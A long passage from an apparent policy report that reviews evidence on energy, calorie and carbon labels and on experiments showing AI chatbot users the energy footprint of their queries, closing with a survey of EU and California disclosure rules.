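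Grades give manufacturers an additional incentive to reach the next threshold. On the refrigerator scale, a model with an index of 52 needs to improve by one point to move from C to B, while a model at 63 needs to improve by 12. Once a model reaches 51, further improvements don't change its grade until it reaches 41, the threshold for an A. A manufacturer could therefore concentrate on models just short of a better grade and neglect others where the same effort would save more energy. The 1999 study doesn't show whether this happened, because it covered American labels, which have no grades.

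A label's effect on manufacturers is hard to separate from that of minimum standards, which ban the least efficient products. From July 2012, for example, EU rules barred manufacturers from introducing most new refrigerators below A+, so models with low grades would have disappeared from European shops even if nobody had looked at the grades.

Randomised experiments avoid this problem because the same standards apply to both groups. They suggest that standards can do much more than information. According to Allcott and Knittel, American fuel-economy standards were expected to raise the average for new cars by 5.7 miles per gallon between 2005 and 2016. Their results were consistent with improvements from information of at most 1.08 miles per gallon in the dealership experiment and 0.29 in the online one.

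Standards achieve this partly by removing options that some people prefer. In the online light-bulb experiment, 23% of the informed group still chose incandescents when both packages cost the same, and some would have paid considerably more for them. Allcott and Taubinsky calculated that these people would lose more from a ban than buyers who had overlooked the running costs would gain. Their main calculation left out environmental damage, and including it could strengthen the case for a ban.

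## Calorie counts and carbon labels on menus

Using a chatbot is more like ordering lunch than buying a refrigerator. People do both often, each choice is small, and they want the food or the answer for its own sake. Calorie counts on menus reduce the calories people order by about 2%, and in most experiments carbon labels have reduced the emissions from meals by 0.6% to 5%.

### Eleven fewer calories per meal

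The best summary of the evidence on calorie labels comes from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of health research. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke, Pechey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies, 16 of them in real restaurants, cafeterias or supermarkets. In its main analysis, which combined 16 randomised studies with 9,850 participants, people who saw calorie labels chose 1.8% fewer calories, or 11 fewer in a 600-calorie meal. That is about two almonds, according to Cochrane's *Calorie labelling leads to modest reductions in selection and consumption*.

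The studies measured different kinds of purchases, so the reviewers first converted each result into standard deviations, a measure of how much choices vary from person to person. The average reduction was 0.06 standard deviations. They then assumed, from a survey of British diets, that a typical meal has 600 calories with a standard deviation of 185:

0.06 × 185 calories ≈ 11 calories

Clarke and colleagues rate this evidence as high-certainty, which means further research is very unlikely to change their confidence in the estimate. The uncertainty range is 1.0% to 2.5%. But participants saw the labels for 13 weeks at most, and often for less than a day, so the estimate is little evidence of whether the effect lasts.

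Labels may have a larger effect on what people eat than on what they order. In eight randomised studies, people shown labels ate 5.9% fewer calories, but the reviewers have little confidence in that figure because the studies were short and done in laboratories. The amount ordered is the better comparison for chatbots, since a query uses energy whether or not anyone reads the answer.

### Keeping the coffee and skipping the muffin

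In 2008, New York City became the first American city to make restaurant chains post calories on their menus. Starbucks gave researchers the records of every transaction at its 222 New York stores and at 94 stores in Boston and Philadelphia, which had no such rule. In *Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants*, Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen (2010) analysed more than 100 million purchases and found that the average calories per purchase in New York fell by 6%, from 247 to 232.

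Calories from drinks hardly changed, while calories from food fell by 14%. About three-quarters of that fall came from people buying fewer food items, and the rest from people choosing lower-calorie ones. Regular customers visited the store as often as before.

Seattle introduced a similar rule in January 2009 but exempted items in the pastry case, so Starbucks posted calories for drinks but not for most of its food. Over the next two months, drink calories fell by about five per purchase and food calories rose by about one. Calorie counts therefore seem to affect mainly the items they describe. A chatbot label that covered only text answers might likewise leave requests for images and video unchanged.

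Purchases at a large fast-food franchise in Louisiana, Texas and Mississippi followed a similar pattern after it added calorie counts in April 2017. *Estimating the effect of calorie menu labeling on calories purchased* (Petimar, Zhang et al., 2019) reports an estimated immediate drop of about 24% in calories from side dishes, compared with 1% for main dishes, and no change for sugary drinks. If AI users responded in the same way, they would still ask their main question but might skip extras such as an accompanying illustration.

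Heavy consumers responded more strongly to calorie counts at Starbucks, as heavy energy users did to home energy reports. Loyalty-card holders who had averaged more than 250 calories per purchase cut that average by 26%. The effect was also larger in neighbourhoods with higher incomes and more college graduates.

### How long the reductions last

At Starbucks, the reduction lasted until the data ended in February 2009, about 11 months after the counts went up, although it shrank over the winter holidays. The fast-food franchise had a less encouraging first year. Average purchases, which often fed more than one person, were about 1,490 calories. They dropped by 60 calories when the labels appeared, then rose by 0.71 calories a week more than the earlier trend predicted. After a year, the remaining reduction was:

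60 − (52 × 0.71) ≈ 23 calories

However, the franchise labelled all its restaurants at once, which left no control group, so Petimar and colleagues had to predict what customers would have bought without labels by extending the trend from the previous two years. When they used only one year of earlier data, the initial drop was 10 calories, small enough to be due to chance, and the rise afterwards was twice as steep.

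A second year of sales data left the effect of calorie counts unclear. Petimar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in the calorie and nutrient content of purchased fast food meals*, found that purchases dropped by a further 82 calories when calorie counts became mandatory nationwide in May 2018, although the franchise's menus had already shown them for a year. The publicity may have renewed people's attention, or seeing counts at other restaurants may have made calories seem more important, but without a control group, the cause could also be something unrelated. By April 2019, purchases were 73 calories below the prediction based on two years of earlier data and 43 calories above the prediction based on one year.

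*Menu Labeling and Calories Purchased in Restaurants* (Rummo, Mijanovich and colleagues, 2023) provides stronger evidence on whether the effect lasts, because it compares labelled and unlabelled restaurants in the same chain. Across 2,329 restaurants, labels were associated with 22 fewer calories per purchase in months 3 to 12 and 25 fewer in the second year. The chain did not assign labels at random, but there is no sign that customers lost interest in them.

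### England's 2022 rule

Since April 2022, food businesses in England with at least 250 employees have had to display calories on their menus. Polden, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the association between the introduction of mandatory calorie labelling*, surveyed 6,578 customers outside cafes, pubs, restaurants and fast-food outlets, about half in late 2021 and the rest in late 2022.

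| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed calorie labels | 16.5% | 31.8% |
| Used them to choose | 2.3% | 6.4% |
| Average underestimate of own meal | 247 calories | 217 calories |
| Average calories bought | 1,007 | 1,081 |

In the last row, people seem to have bought more calories, but the two groups of customers differed. After adjusting for this, the researchers found an increase of only 11 calories, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 27 to a rise of 50.

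The finding of "no effect" in England is consistent with the Cochrane review. A 1.8% reduction on a 1,007-calorie meal would be 18 calories, well within the range. Polden and colleagues designed their survey to detect a fall of 47 calories, or about 7%, which an earlier Cochrane review had suggested in 2018. The English results make an effect that large unlikely, but they can't distinguish a small effect from none.

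*Changes in out-of-home food purchasing following the introduction of England’s calorie labelling* (Kalbus, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used purchase records from a panel of about 7,500 people to compare England with Scotland and Wales, where the labelling rule did not apply. The estimated initial change in weekly calories bought outside the home was −4%, with a range from −20% to +12%. Many chains had added labels across Britain, so the researchers left large chains out of the comparison group. They also had only 13 weeks of data from before the rule, because pandemic restrictions had distorted earlier purchases.

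A large average effect is implausible because few people used the labels. The share of people using them rose by about four percentage points. If each additional user had ordered a hypothetical 200 fewer calories, the average would have fallen by only eight calories, or less than 1%.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in study size. With 100 million purchases, researchers can detect a difference of a few calories, but small surveys often can't detect a difference of 50. For example, *Evaluation of the impact of calorie labeling on McDonald’s restaurant menus* compared McDonald's with five unlabelled chains in New England and found a reduction of 19 calories among adults. The margin of error ran from 112 fewer calories to 75 more, so the result is compatible with no effect, the Starbucks effect or a much larger one.

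People also have to notice a label before they can respond to it. Polden and colleagues cite a figure of 60% for the share of American customers who noticed calorie counts, nearly twice the share in their English survey. English businesses often displayed the counts poorly. About 80% of the outlets that researchers checked provided calorie information, but only 15% met every requirement. *Assessing the impact of a mandatory calorie labelling policy* reports that the share of people in England who noticed nutrition information rose from 16.0% in 2020 to 25.8% in 2022. The increase was only 4.8 percentage points larger than in places without such a policy, so some of it may not be due to the rule.

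Customers who do notice the counts may learn that an item has fewer calories than they thought. Starbucks customers tended to overestimate the calories in their drinks, although English customers underestimated those in their meals. In New York, sales of a 250-calorie vanilla latte rose slightly after the counts appeared, possibly because people had expected it to have more calories.

Repeat visits could strengthen the effect, because people have more chances to notice and remember the numbers, or weaken it, because people get used to the numbers and stop noticing them. At Starbucks, the most frequent cardholders reduced their calories slightly less than the others. The difference is small, but it matters for chatbots because regular users would see a label far more often than anyone sees a menu.

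### Carbon labels on meals

Carbon labels are a closer match for AI footprints than calorie counts are, because the benefit of a lower-carbon meal goes almost entirely to other people, while someone who orders fewer calories may benefit personally. *The Effectiveness of Carbon Labels* (Schulze-Tilling, 2025) cites earlier field experiments in canteens, supermarkets and online food delivery that found reductions in emissions of 1% to 5%.

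In one of these experiments, Lohmann and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 80,000 meal choices at five university cafeterias in Cambridge. Labels made diners about 2.7 percentage points less likely to choose a high-carbon meal, and average emissions fell by about 4%. Most diners who switched chose medium-footprint meals rather than the greenest ones. Meat sales fell, while sales of medium-footprint fish, vegetarian and vegan meals rose. An AI user who responds to a label might similarly move from the largest model to a medium one and not consider the smallest.

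Schulze-Tilling got a similar result at the University of Bonn. For seven weeks, one canteen showed each meal's emissions in kilograms with a traffic-light colour, and emissions fell by about 4%. The effect did not weaken while the labels were up. The study covered more than 125,000 purchases by almost 10,000 customers.

The largest experiment, Ho and Page's *Got Beef with Beef* (2025), randomly assigned labels among more than 200,000 customers of an American meal-kit company. The labels reduced customers' carbon footprints by only 0.6%, the smallest effect among these experiments, and Ho and Page warn that labels may even increase some customers' footprints. Because the participants were customers of a commercial service rather than diners at a university canteen, they may be a better guide to how a large chatbot's users would respond.

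The label's format may also matter. Table.Media's *Experiment* (2023) describes a test with more than 8,000 cafeteria visitors in which the most effective label gave a meal's environmental cost in euros. Emissions fell by almost 10%. That format could backfire on a chatbot, because the environmental cost of a typical text query would be a tiny fraction of a cent.

### What a label is worth as a carbon price

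A 4% reduction is hard to judge on its own because it depends on the menu. A canteen that serves beef next to lentils can cut its emissions more than one that serves chicken next to lentils. Schulze-Tilling therefore asked how high a carbon tax would need to be to have the same effect in the same canteen.

In the first Bonn experiment, 289 participants stated the most they would pay for each of several lunches. Some then priced the same meals again after seeing carbon labels, while a control group did so without labels. One of each person's decisions counted for real, which gave them a reason to answer honestly.

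Schulze-Tilling estimates that a carbon label has the same effect on diners as a charge of €120 per tonne of emissions. Suppose a beef dish causes 2 kg of emissions. The label would then have the same effect as a 24-cent charge, so a diner willing to pay up to €3.00 for the dish without a label would pay up to €2.76 with one. Schulze-Tilling got a similar figure from the canteen experiment by comparing the labels' effect with customers' responses to more than a year of price changes.

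By that measure, the labels were fairly powerful. The European Union's emissions trading system priced carbon at about €70 a tonne at the time, and Germany's carbon tax on petrol was about a third of €120. But at €120 a tonne, the emissions from a thousand median Gemini prompts would cost only about 0.4 cents using Google's own carbon factor, or 1.1 cents using the location-based one. If people responded to an AI label only in proportion to the emissions, they would hardly respond at all.

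### Attention matters more than new information

People may not respond in proportion, because carbon labels do more than correct their estimates. In another experiment, Schulze-Tilling asked 444 participants to guess the footprints of meals before showing them the labels. If the labels worked only by correcting mistakes, participants should want a meal less after guessing too low and more after guessing too high.

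Those who had guessed too low responded more strongly, but much of the reaction to high-emission meals was the same whatever people had guessed. Another group got a prompt that drew attention to emissions without giving figures. Schulze-Tilling concludes from that group's choices that attention explains more of the labels' effect than new information does. In a 2023 draft of their paper, Ho and Page also found evidence that carbon labels work by drawing attention to emissions rather than by teaching people about them.

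In Bonn, the effect seemed to continue for three weeks after the canteen took the labels down. This fits the explanation less well, because the menu no longer drew attention to emissions. Diners may have remembered which meals had red labels, or got used to ordering something else.

The calorie evidence is also mixed. In surveys at Seattle Starbucks stores, customers said calories mattered more to them after the stores posted calorie counts, which suggests that the counts drew attention to calories. But New York customers who also bought from Starbucks outside the city changed their choices there too, even though those stores posted no counts. Bollinger and colleagues interpret this as evidence that customers had learned from the counts. In England, people's calorie estimates became more accurate, but there was no detectable change in what they bought.

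If labels work mainly by drawing attention, the position of an AI label matters more than its precision. Canteen diners see the labels while choosing, so the closest equivalent is a label in the model menu or next to the send button. People might also respond to a prominent label more strongly than the harm warrants. Schulze-Tilling raises this possibility for food, since €120 may be more than the damage a tonne of carbon dioxide causes. Estimates of that damage range from below €50 to well above €160.

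### What restaurants changed

Calorie labels could help even customers who ignore them if restaurants respond by offering lighter food. *Changes in Calorie Content of Menu Items at Large Chain Restaurants* (Grummon, Petimar and colleagues, 2021) followed 59 American chains from 2012 to 2019. The chains did not change the calories in dishes that stayed on the menu, but dishes introduced after labelling had on average 113 fewer calories, or about 25% less, than those introduced before it.

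English businesses made a smaller change of the same kind. Kalbus and colleagues cite an average reduction of nine calories per menu item after the 2022 rule. According to Polden and colleagues, a comparison of English menus found that companies had removed high-calorie items and added lower-calorie ones, but hadn't changed the recipes of the dishes they kept. A new recipe for a well-known burger might upset its loyal customers, who would have no expectations of a new dish.

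These comparisons can't prove that labels caused the changes, since tastes may have been moving towards lighter food anyway. Customers also don't necessarily order fewer calories when the menu gets lighter. Still, a fall of nine calories per item is close to the effect of labels on what people choose from an unchanged menu, so studies that look only at customers could miss much of the benefit. Kalbus and colleagues, for example, used calorie values from a single point in time for each item. AI companies replace their models much more often than restaurants replace menu items, so they would have more opportunities to respond to labels by changing what they offer.

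Labels did not necessarily make restaurants lose money. Calorie counts did not significantly change Starbucks' revenue on average, and revenue rose by 3% at stores within 100 metres of a Dunkin' Donuts, perhaps because the counts made the competitor look worse. Ho and Page found that carbon labels increased the meal-kit company's profits by 0.9% and customer retention by 1.1%. Companies therefore have a reason to voluntarily adopt labels that customers like, even if those labels do little for the climate.

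### The discomfort of knowing

Labels can also make a meal less enjoyable. A diner who sees a red label and orders the beef anyway feels guilty without helping the environment. Schulze-Tilling lists Thunström (2019) among the studies that have measured such effects by asking people what the information is worth to them, as Allcott and Kessler did for home energy reports.

In Bonn, fewer than 10% of participants preferred not to have carbon labels. In two of the three experiments, their answers affected whether they would see labels, so they had a reason to answer truthfully. By comparison, 34% of gas customers in New York did not want home energy reports even for free. In an earlier version of the paper, Schulze Tilling estimated that carbon labels make consumers better off on average.

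However, an average can hide serious harm to a few people, and calorie counts are the clearest example. People with experience of eating disorders have opposed England's rule because they fear relapse. Kalbus and colleagues cite interviews in which such people said the labels harmed their recovery, and argue that policymakers should weigh these risks against the labels' benefits, which in England have so far been too small to detect.

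## Experiments that showed footprints to chatbot users

Since 2025, several researchers have tested footprint labels directly on chatbot users, who may not respond as refrigerator buyers and canteen diners do. In the largest experiment, an energy grade made people about eight times as likely to choose a lighter model, though a worse answer would have had no consequences for them. The studies that recorded everyday use had at most eleven participants each, and none found that people asked fewer questions.

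### An energy grade in the model menu

Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, asked 365 people in the UK to use a chatbot to plan a week's holiday for two on a budget of £2,000. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and earned £1 for about ten minutes' work.

Before starting, each participant chose between two models with the same invented name, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. A randomly chosen 173 also saw an energy grade styled like the EU's appliance label, an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star one. The other 192 saw only the stars.

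| | Chose the three-star model | Chose the five-star model | Share choosing three stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars only | 9 | 183 | 4.7% |
| Stars and energy grade | 68 | 105 | 39.3% |

The grade increased the three-star model's share by about 35 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of roughly 27 to 42, and made people 8.4 times as likely to choose it. Klesel and Messer report an increase of more than 12 times, which is larger because it compares odds, the number of people who chose the model divided by the number who didn't. Those odds rose from 9/183 to 68/105.

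One statistic in the paper appears to be wrong. A chi-square test measures how far the counts in a table are from what they would be if the grade had made no difference. For each of the four cells, it takes

(actual count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

and adds up the results. Overall, 77 of the 365 participants chose the three-star model, so without any effect there would have been about 40.5 of them in the first row and 36.5 in the second. The four results add up to 65.5, but the paper reports 269.63. The conclusion survives, because any value above 3.84 meets the usual standard of evidence, and chance alone would produce 65.5 less than once in a trillion experiments.

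The grade had a stronger effect on people who said they felt responsible for saving energy and resources. However, participants answered questions about this after the task, and choosing the efficient model might have led some of them to describe themselves as greener.

### Why real menus would probably show less

Nobody was going to take the holiday, and participants earned the same £1 whether the plan was good or bad, so they lost very little by giving up two stars. People could respond less when they have something real to lose, as seems to have happened with water heaters.

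The models were also unfamiliar to the participants. They had only the stars and perhaps a grade to go on, while a regular ChatGPT user has habits and a good idea of which model works for them. Participants also had to spend at least 30 seconds on the page before choosing. In a real chatbot, people can keep the default model for months without opening the menu, so they would not see a grade inside it.

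The group without grades also had no reason to pick the three-star model, which explains why hardly anyone did. Real lighter models often have other advantages, such as speed, so some people already use them, and a grade could not make those people switch.

The stars, however, may have reduced the effect, because they showed people that the efficient model was clearly worse. More people might choose a lighter model that does the job equally well. On balance, Klesel and Messer expect a smaller effect in real use, and they caution against applying the result to medical, legal or financial questions. It is also unclear from the experiment whether anyone would still choose the efficient model after repeated use.

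### The same model, rated worse

Both options ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini, but participants didn't know this. Among those who saw the grades, people who picked the efficient option were less satisfied with the chatbot. Their median rating was 5.33 out of 7, compared with 6.00 for people who picked the five-star option. They also rated its answers as less accurate and reliable, with a median of 5.00 compared with 5.33.

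Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people experience what they expect. That is plausible, but people chose their own model, and those who picked the efficient one may already have been more critical of AI. The stars are also a more likely cause than the energy grade, because the star ratings showed the efficient model as worse. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly choosing which model to tell people they had.

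If the effect is real, it could reduce the energy a label saves, because someone who believes the efficient model gave a poor answer may ask the larger one too, and both answers use energy. Klesel and Messer suggest that designers mention a lighter model's strengths, such as faster answers, or make it the default. They also suggest automatically sending each query to the smallest model that can handle it, while letting users override the choice.

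The researchers also wondered whether choosing the efficient model would make people feel entitled to use it more, which psychologists call moral licensing. The median number of queries was 4.5 among people who chose the efficient model and 4 among the others, and average query length was almost the same. But the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting a difference in the number of queries as small as the one observed, and a 12% chance for query length, so it provides little evidence for or against moral licensing in chatbot use.

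These figures compare people who made different choices, rather than the two randomly assigned groups. The paper doesn't compare everyone who saw the grades with everyone who didn't. That comparison would have shown whether the grades changed how much people used the chatbot.

### Wilting plants and second thoughts

*Evaluating Visual Nudges and User Trade-Offs for Sustainable Computing in AI Interfaces*, presented by Starke, Dauth and colleagues in June 2026, describes a smaller experiment on whether an icon has any effect beyond that of a written description. The researchers showed 93 people mock-ups of a chatbot and asked them to imagine requesting a recipe, a document summary and an image. For each request, participants chose between three options that differed in speed, quality and environmental impact. All participants could read whether an option's impact was low, moderate or high,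 but one of the two groups also saw a healthy green plant, a drooping yellow one or a dead red one.

The plant icons increased the share of low-impact choices from 17.8% to 23.8%. People who saw them accepted low-quality answers 15.1% of the time, compared with 7.8% for people who didn't, but were no more willing to wait. Both groups had the same written information, which suggests that the icons worked by drawing attention, as carbon labels on meals seem to.

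The evidence for even this small effect is fairly weak. Each person made nine choices, which probably resembled one another, so the 837 choices provide less evidence than 837 choices from different people would. The group without plants also saw a slightly different layout. Three of the nine options had low impact, so people choosing at random would have picked one a third of the time. Both groups picked them less often, probably because none offered high quality or a fast answer.

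Arriaga, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *The Generative Energy Arena (GEA)*, got a much larger response by asking people to reconsider. On their website, users put a question to two unnamed models from the same family, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and voted for the better answer. If users voted for the larger model, the researchers told them that the other answer had used less energy and asked whether they would change their vote, assuming some loss of quality. Users changed about 46% of these votes.

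That figure is weak evidence of what people would do in a chatbot. Both models had already answered, so users who switched their vote gave up nothing and saved no energy. The site never asked users who preferred the smaller model to reconsider, so votes could move in only one direction. The experiment also had no control group that was asked to reconsider without being told about energy, and people may change their minds simply because someone asks. At least 83% of the 694 questions probably came from students doing an assignment for an online course at the researchers' own university, who could easily have guessed which response the researchers hoped for.

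The researchers also report that the smaller models won more than 75% of comparisons once people knew about the energy. Their formula counts every tie as a win for the smaller model. Suppose each model wins 40% of the first votes and the remaining 20% are ties. If 46% of the larger model's supporters switch, the smaller model gets

40% + 20% + (0.46 × 40%) ≈ 78%

About a quarter of that total comes from people who had no preference and never saw the question about energy.

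### What users believe about AI's energy use

In March and April 2025, Patkar, Rani and colleagues surveyed 77 people, mostly academics, software developers and students, to find out what users already believed (*From Perception to Action*, 2026). Almost 95% said they had at least some awareness of AI's energy use, but the researchers conclude that 88% misjudged it.

The 88% figure is doubtful. It equals 68 people, the number who said that a ChatGPT query uses two, five or ten times as much energy as a Google search. By the paper's own figures, the ratio is about 7.5 to 10, so the 25 people who answered ten were roughly correct.

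The researchers also asked how many queries use as much energy as fully charging an iPhone 14. They put the answer at 30 to 40, but the options were 20, 50, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, so none was correct. Their numbers imply that a charge takes about 12 Wh. At Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt, 50 would have been correct.

The answers still indicate whether people guessed too high or too low. Forty-one of the 77 chose 100 queries or more, which means they thought a query used at most about a third of Altman's average. Only 17 chose 20, which overstates the use per query. An accurate label would therefore have made AI look worse to more of these people than it would have reassured, contrary to the suggestion that most people worry too much. But 100 was the middle option, which people often pick when they are unsure, and this group knew more about technology than most chatbot users.

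About 69% of respondents liked the idea of an efficient mode, but only 39% would choose a more efficient model if it performed worse, while 31% would not and the rest were unsure. About 82% agreed that companies should be transparent about their chatbots' energy use, but only 40% wanted energy information themselves, so many people may support disclosure without intending to read it.

### A week with GPTFootprint

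GPTFootprint, the browser extension for ChatGPT, was an early test of what people do when a number appears every time they use a chatbot, which surveys can't show. In *GPTFOOTPRINT*, Graves, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave it to nine college students for a week. A panel that the students couldn't close showed running totals of their energy use, in hours of powering a light bulb, and their water use, in cups. It also showed a score out of 100 that fell with each query, faster if the queries came close together. After every seven queries, a pop-up suggested a break.

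The students said they had learned a lot, and four of the nine cared more about the impact of their queries afterwards. But their total queries rose 19%, from 113 in a week before the trial to 134 during it. One student, who had writing to do, went from one query to 16 and accounted for 15 of the 21 extra queries. Four students used ChatGPT more, four used it less and one didn't change. The trial had no control group, so it can't show what the students would have done without the extension, and a single essay deadline could hide a modest reduction in use.

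The reasons the students gave for not cutting back are more useful than the totals:

- ChatGPT was too useful to give up, especially for job applications and required writing.
- One person's queries made little difference to the total.
- Companies, rather than users, should deal with the impact.

Several students felt guilty but continued anyway. As Graves and colleagues note, wasting petrol costs a driver money, while an extra query helps the user and does them no direct harm. The students also got used to the reminders. They closed all ten pop-ups within a minute, and after seven of them they sent another query in less than ten minutes. One student did use ChatGPT less, but because the panel blocked part of the screen rather than because of the information it showed.

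The extension's figures per query, 2.9 Wh of energy and 16.9 mL of water, were about 12 and 65 times the medians Google published later that year. One student said the total was more water than she regularly drank. She sent 29 queries that week, so the panel would have shown about half a litre, or two cups. Using Google's figure, the total would have been about one and a half teaspoons. The larger figures didn't clearly reduce use, so there is little reason to expect smaller ones to have more effect, although nine students are too few to be sure.

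### Five days with an efficient mode

Patkar and colleagues built a chatbot that let users respond to energy figures by switching modes, which is easier than asking fewer questions. The three modes were Performance (GPT-4o), Balanced (GPT-4o mini) and Energy-Efficient (GPT-4.1 nano). The chatbot showed an energy estimate before and after each query and a running total, all in familiar units such as phone charges. Eleven people from the researchers' own networks used it for their usual tasks over about five working days.

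The eleven users sent 155 of their 278 queries (55.8%) in the efficient mode, and ten said they regularly switched to it when accuracy wasn't critical. The group didn't write shorter queries, and made most of their visits to the running total on the first day. A label in the model menu might therefore change how people use chatbots more than advice to write concisely would.

The chatbot estimated energy from the number of tokens:

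energy = (a × tokens read) + (b × tokens written) + 0.02 Wh

The values of a and b depend on the mode. For a 100-token query and a 400-token answer, the formula gives 0.37 Wh in Performance mode and 0.03 Wh in the efficient mode, a difference of almost 14 times.

By this method, the group used 164.72 Wh. Patkar and colleagues calculate that the same queries would have used 309.44 Wh if everyone had always chosen Performance mode, so they report a saving of 47%. How much of that saving came from the display is unknown, because nobody knows which modes these people would have chosen without it. Some or all of the saving might have happened anyway, since many people might use a small model for simple questions because it is fast. If half of it would have, the display cut energy use by 31%.

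The calculation also assumes that the larger model would have received the same queries and produced answers of the same length. A user who got a weak answer from the efficient mode may have asked again, and any such repeats count as efficient queries in the results. Participants received daily reminders to use the chatbot and daily questions about their awareness of energy, so they probably knew which mode the researchers wanted them to choose.

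The distribution of energy use is more reliable than the saving, though both depend on the same formula. Performance mode handled about a quarter of the queries but used 89% of the energy, and three of the eleven users accounted for 77% of the total. The researchers' figures imply that queries sent in Performance mode averaged about 2.1 Wh, while those sent in the other two modes would have averaged 0.8 Wh if sent in Performance mode. People mostly moved their lighter work to the smaller models and kept the heavy work on the large one, where switching would have saved the most.

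### Two more pilots and their figures

Two other browser extensions have had even less testing. Giudici, Vitali and Brambilla (2026), in *Empowering Users toward Environmentally Sustainable Digital Practices*, tested one, Carbon Tracker, on ten university staff. In a single session, the participants did two writing tasks without it and two with it. Their average score for feeling able to act sustainably rose from 4.2 out of 7 before the session to 4.8 afterwards, a result at the edge of statistical significance. Their average score for believing that such actions make a difference fell from 5.8 to 5.3, which could easily be chance. The researchers did not test whether anyone used ChatGPT less.

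*A Token-Level Framework for Quantifying ChatGPT’s Environmental Impacts*, published in May 2026 by a high-school student in Minnesota, describes a pilot test of the other extension, PromptFootprint, on three people, including the student. The paper reports that they used 19% fewer tokens to produce a study guide when they could see the footprint. It also includes a simulated group of 15, which the student created by adding random variation to the pilot results and then adjusting the averages to match them. The simulation could therefore only reproduce the 19%, and it provides no further evidence. Full results from real participants have yet to appear.

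In that pilot, the number of queries fell 46%, from 13 to 7, much more than the number of tokens. People apparently combined several requests into one. Counting only queries would have greatly overstated the energy saved.

The extensions also disagree about energy. The table shows what each method gives for the same exchange, with 200 tokens read and 800 written.

| Display | Model | Energy |
|---|---|---|
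| Patkar and colleagues, efficient mode | GPT-4.1 nano | 0.03 Wh |
| Patkar and colleagues, Performance mode | GPT-4o | 0.7 Wh |
| PromptFootprint | GPT-4o | 1.1 Wh |
| GPTFootprint | any ChatGPT model | 2.9 Wh |
| Carbon Tracker | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5 Wh |

The highest figure is for the oldest model and is six times the Performance figure for GPT-4o. One Carbon Tracker user called the emissions "fascinating and scary", but might not have been scared by a figure from a different formula. In its pilot, PromptFootprint reported 16.31 Wh for a 593-token query, about 26 times what its own GPT-4o method would give. The paper estimates that GPT-5 needs at most 14 times as much energy as GPT-4o, so the use of a newer model can't fully explain the gap. Reactions to figures like these don't reliably predict how people would respond to accurate ones.

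### The trial that is missing

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned footprint labels to people using their own chatbot accounts over several months. An AI company could run one by choosing accounts at random, without asking for volunteers, and dividing them into four groups:

- no label
- an energy and water figure under each answer
- an energy grade beside each model in the menu
- a monthly total, compared with the median user's

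Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of a label shown after the answer from that of a label shown before the choice. The fourth group would test the method that worked for home energy reports. After three months, the company could remove the labels from a random half of each labelled group and follow everyone for another three months to see whether any effects last.

The main outcome should be the total energy each account uses, since people can send fewer queries without using fewer tokens, or switch to a lighter model but repeat their questions. The company would also need to record which models people chose and how often they repeated a question. Researchers could survey a random sample from every group to find out whether people had moved some of their work to another chatbot. To measure how much knowing the model lowers people's ratings of its answers, researchers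 could have people rate answers without knowing which model wrote them, and compare those ratings with the ones from users who knew.

The figures would have to come from the company's own measurements of each model, and the labels should link to the details that Garland and Heneghan recommend disclosing.

Such a trial would need a lot of people, because the effect is probably small and energy use varies widely. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a common rule of thumb is:

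people per group = 16 × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

Suppose the standard deviation of energy use across users is twice the average, and the label cuts use by 2%, as the early home energy reports did. Each group would then need 16 × (2 ÷ 0.02)², or 160,000 people. If each account's use before the trial explained three-quarters of the variation, 40,000 per group would be enough. A university team recruiting from its own networks could not reach that many people, but a service with hundreds of millions of users easily could.

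France's public service compar:IA could answer part of the question sooner. It had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, and it already estimates the energy used for each answer. Termignon and colleagues report no test of whether these estimates change behaviour, but the site could show them to a random half of visitors before they vote instead of after. This would add the control group that the Generative Energy Arena lacked. The trial could not measure whether any effect lasted, because compar:IA has no user accounts and can't follow people between visits. Its visitors also come to compare models, often as part of a class, so only a trial inside an everyday chatbot would show what people do when they just want an answer.

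## Disclosure rules in the European Union and California

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor California requires AI companies to show users how much energy or water a query uses, and no bill that would do so appears to be pending in either place. Lawmakers have not waited for a trial on chatbot users to write disclosure rules, but their existing and planned rules cover models, data centres and whole companies.

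| Measure | Status | What it covers | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, energy documentation | law | energy use of a general-purpose AI model | regulators, on request |
| EU label for AI models | idea under study | energy use and emissions of AI | undecided |
| EU data-centre rating | revised draft, July 2026 | energy and water efficiency of a building | the public |
| California company reports | law, first reports due November 2026 | a company's own emissions and those from energy it buys | the state regulator and the public |
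| California supply-chain reports | blocked by a court | emissions of suppliers and customers | nobody for now |

### What AI developers must document in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind the big chatbots, to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, it must include the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers must give this documentation to national authorities or the European Commission's AI Office on request, but they don't have to publish the energy figure. The act has no rules for data centres and leaves their efficiency to voluntary codes of conduct, according to White & Case's *Data centres and energy consumption*.

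The Commission is also considering an AI energy and emissions label that users might see. It has ordered a study of how to measure AI's energy use and emissions, both in training and in everyday use, and the results could shape the label. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a consultation for the study that was aimed at developers, companies that deploy AI and their suppliers. The Commission asked them whether they could get the necessary data and which performance indicators would be suitable. These questions are about measurement and don't address whether a label would change anyone's choices, which the companies consulted are not the best people to ask about.

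A label would also need a legal basis, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*, reported in April that the Commission had none under the AI Act. The act lets regulators demand documents from developers, but that does not include the power to make them label their products. Planned legislation on cloud computing and AI might give the Commission that power. White & Case had expected the Commission to propose the legislation by early 2026, but lawyers were still calling it "forthcoming" in July. Once it is proposed, the European Parliament and the member states must agree on a text, which usually takes more than a year.

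### Grades for buildings

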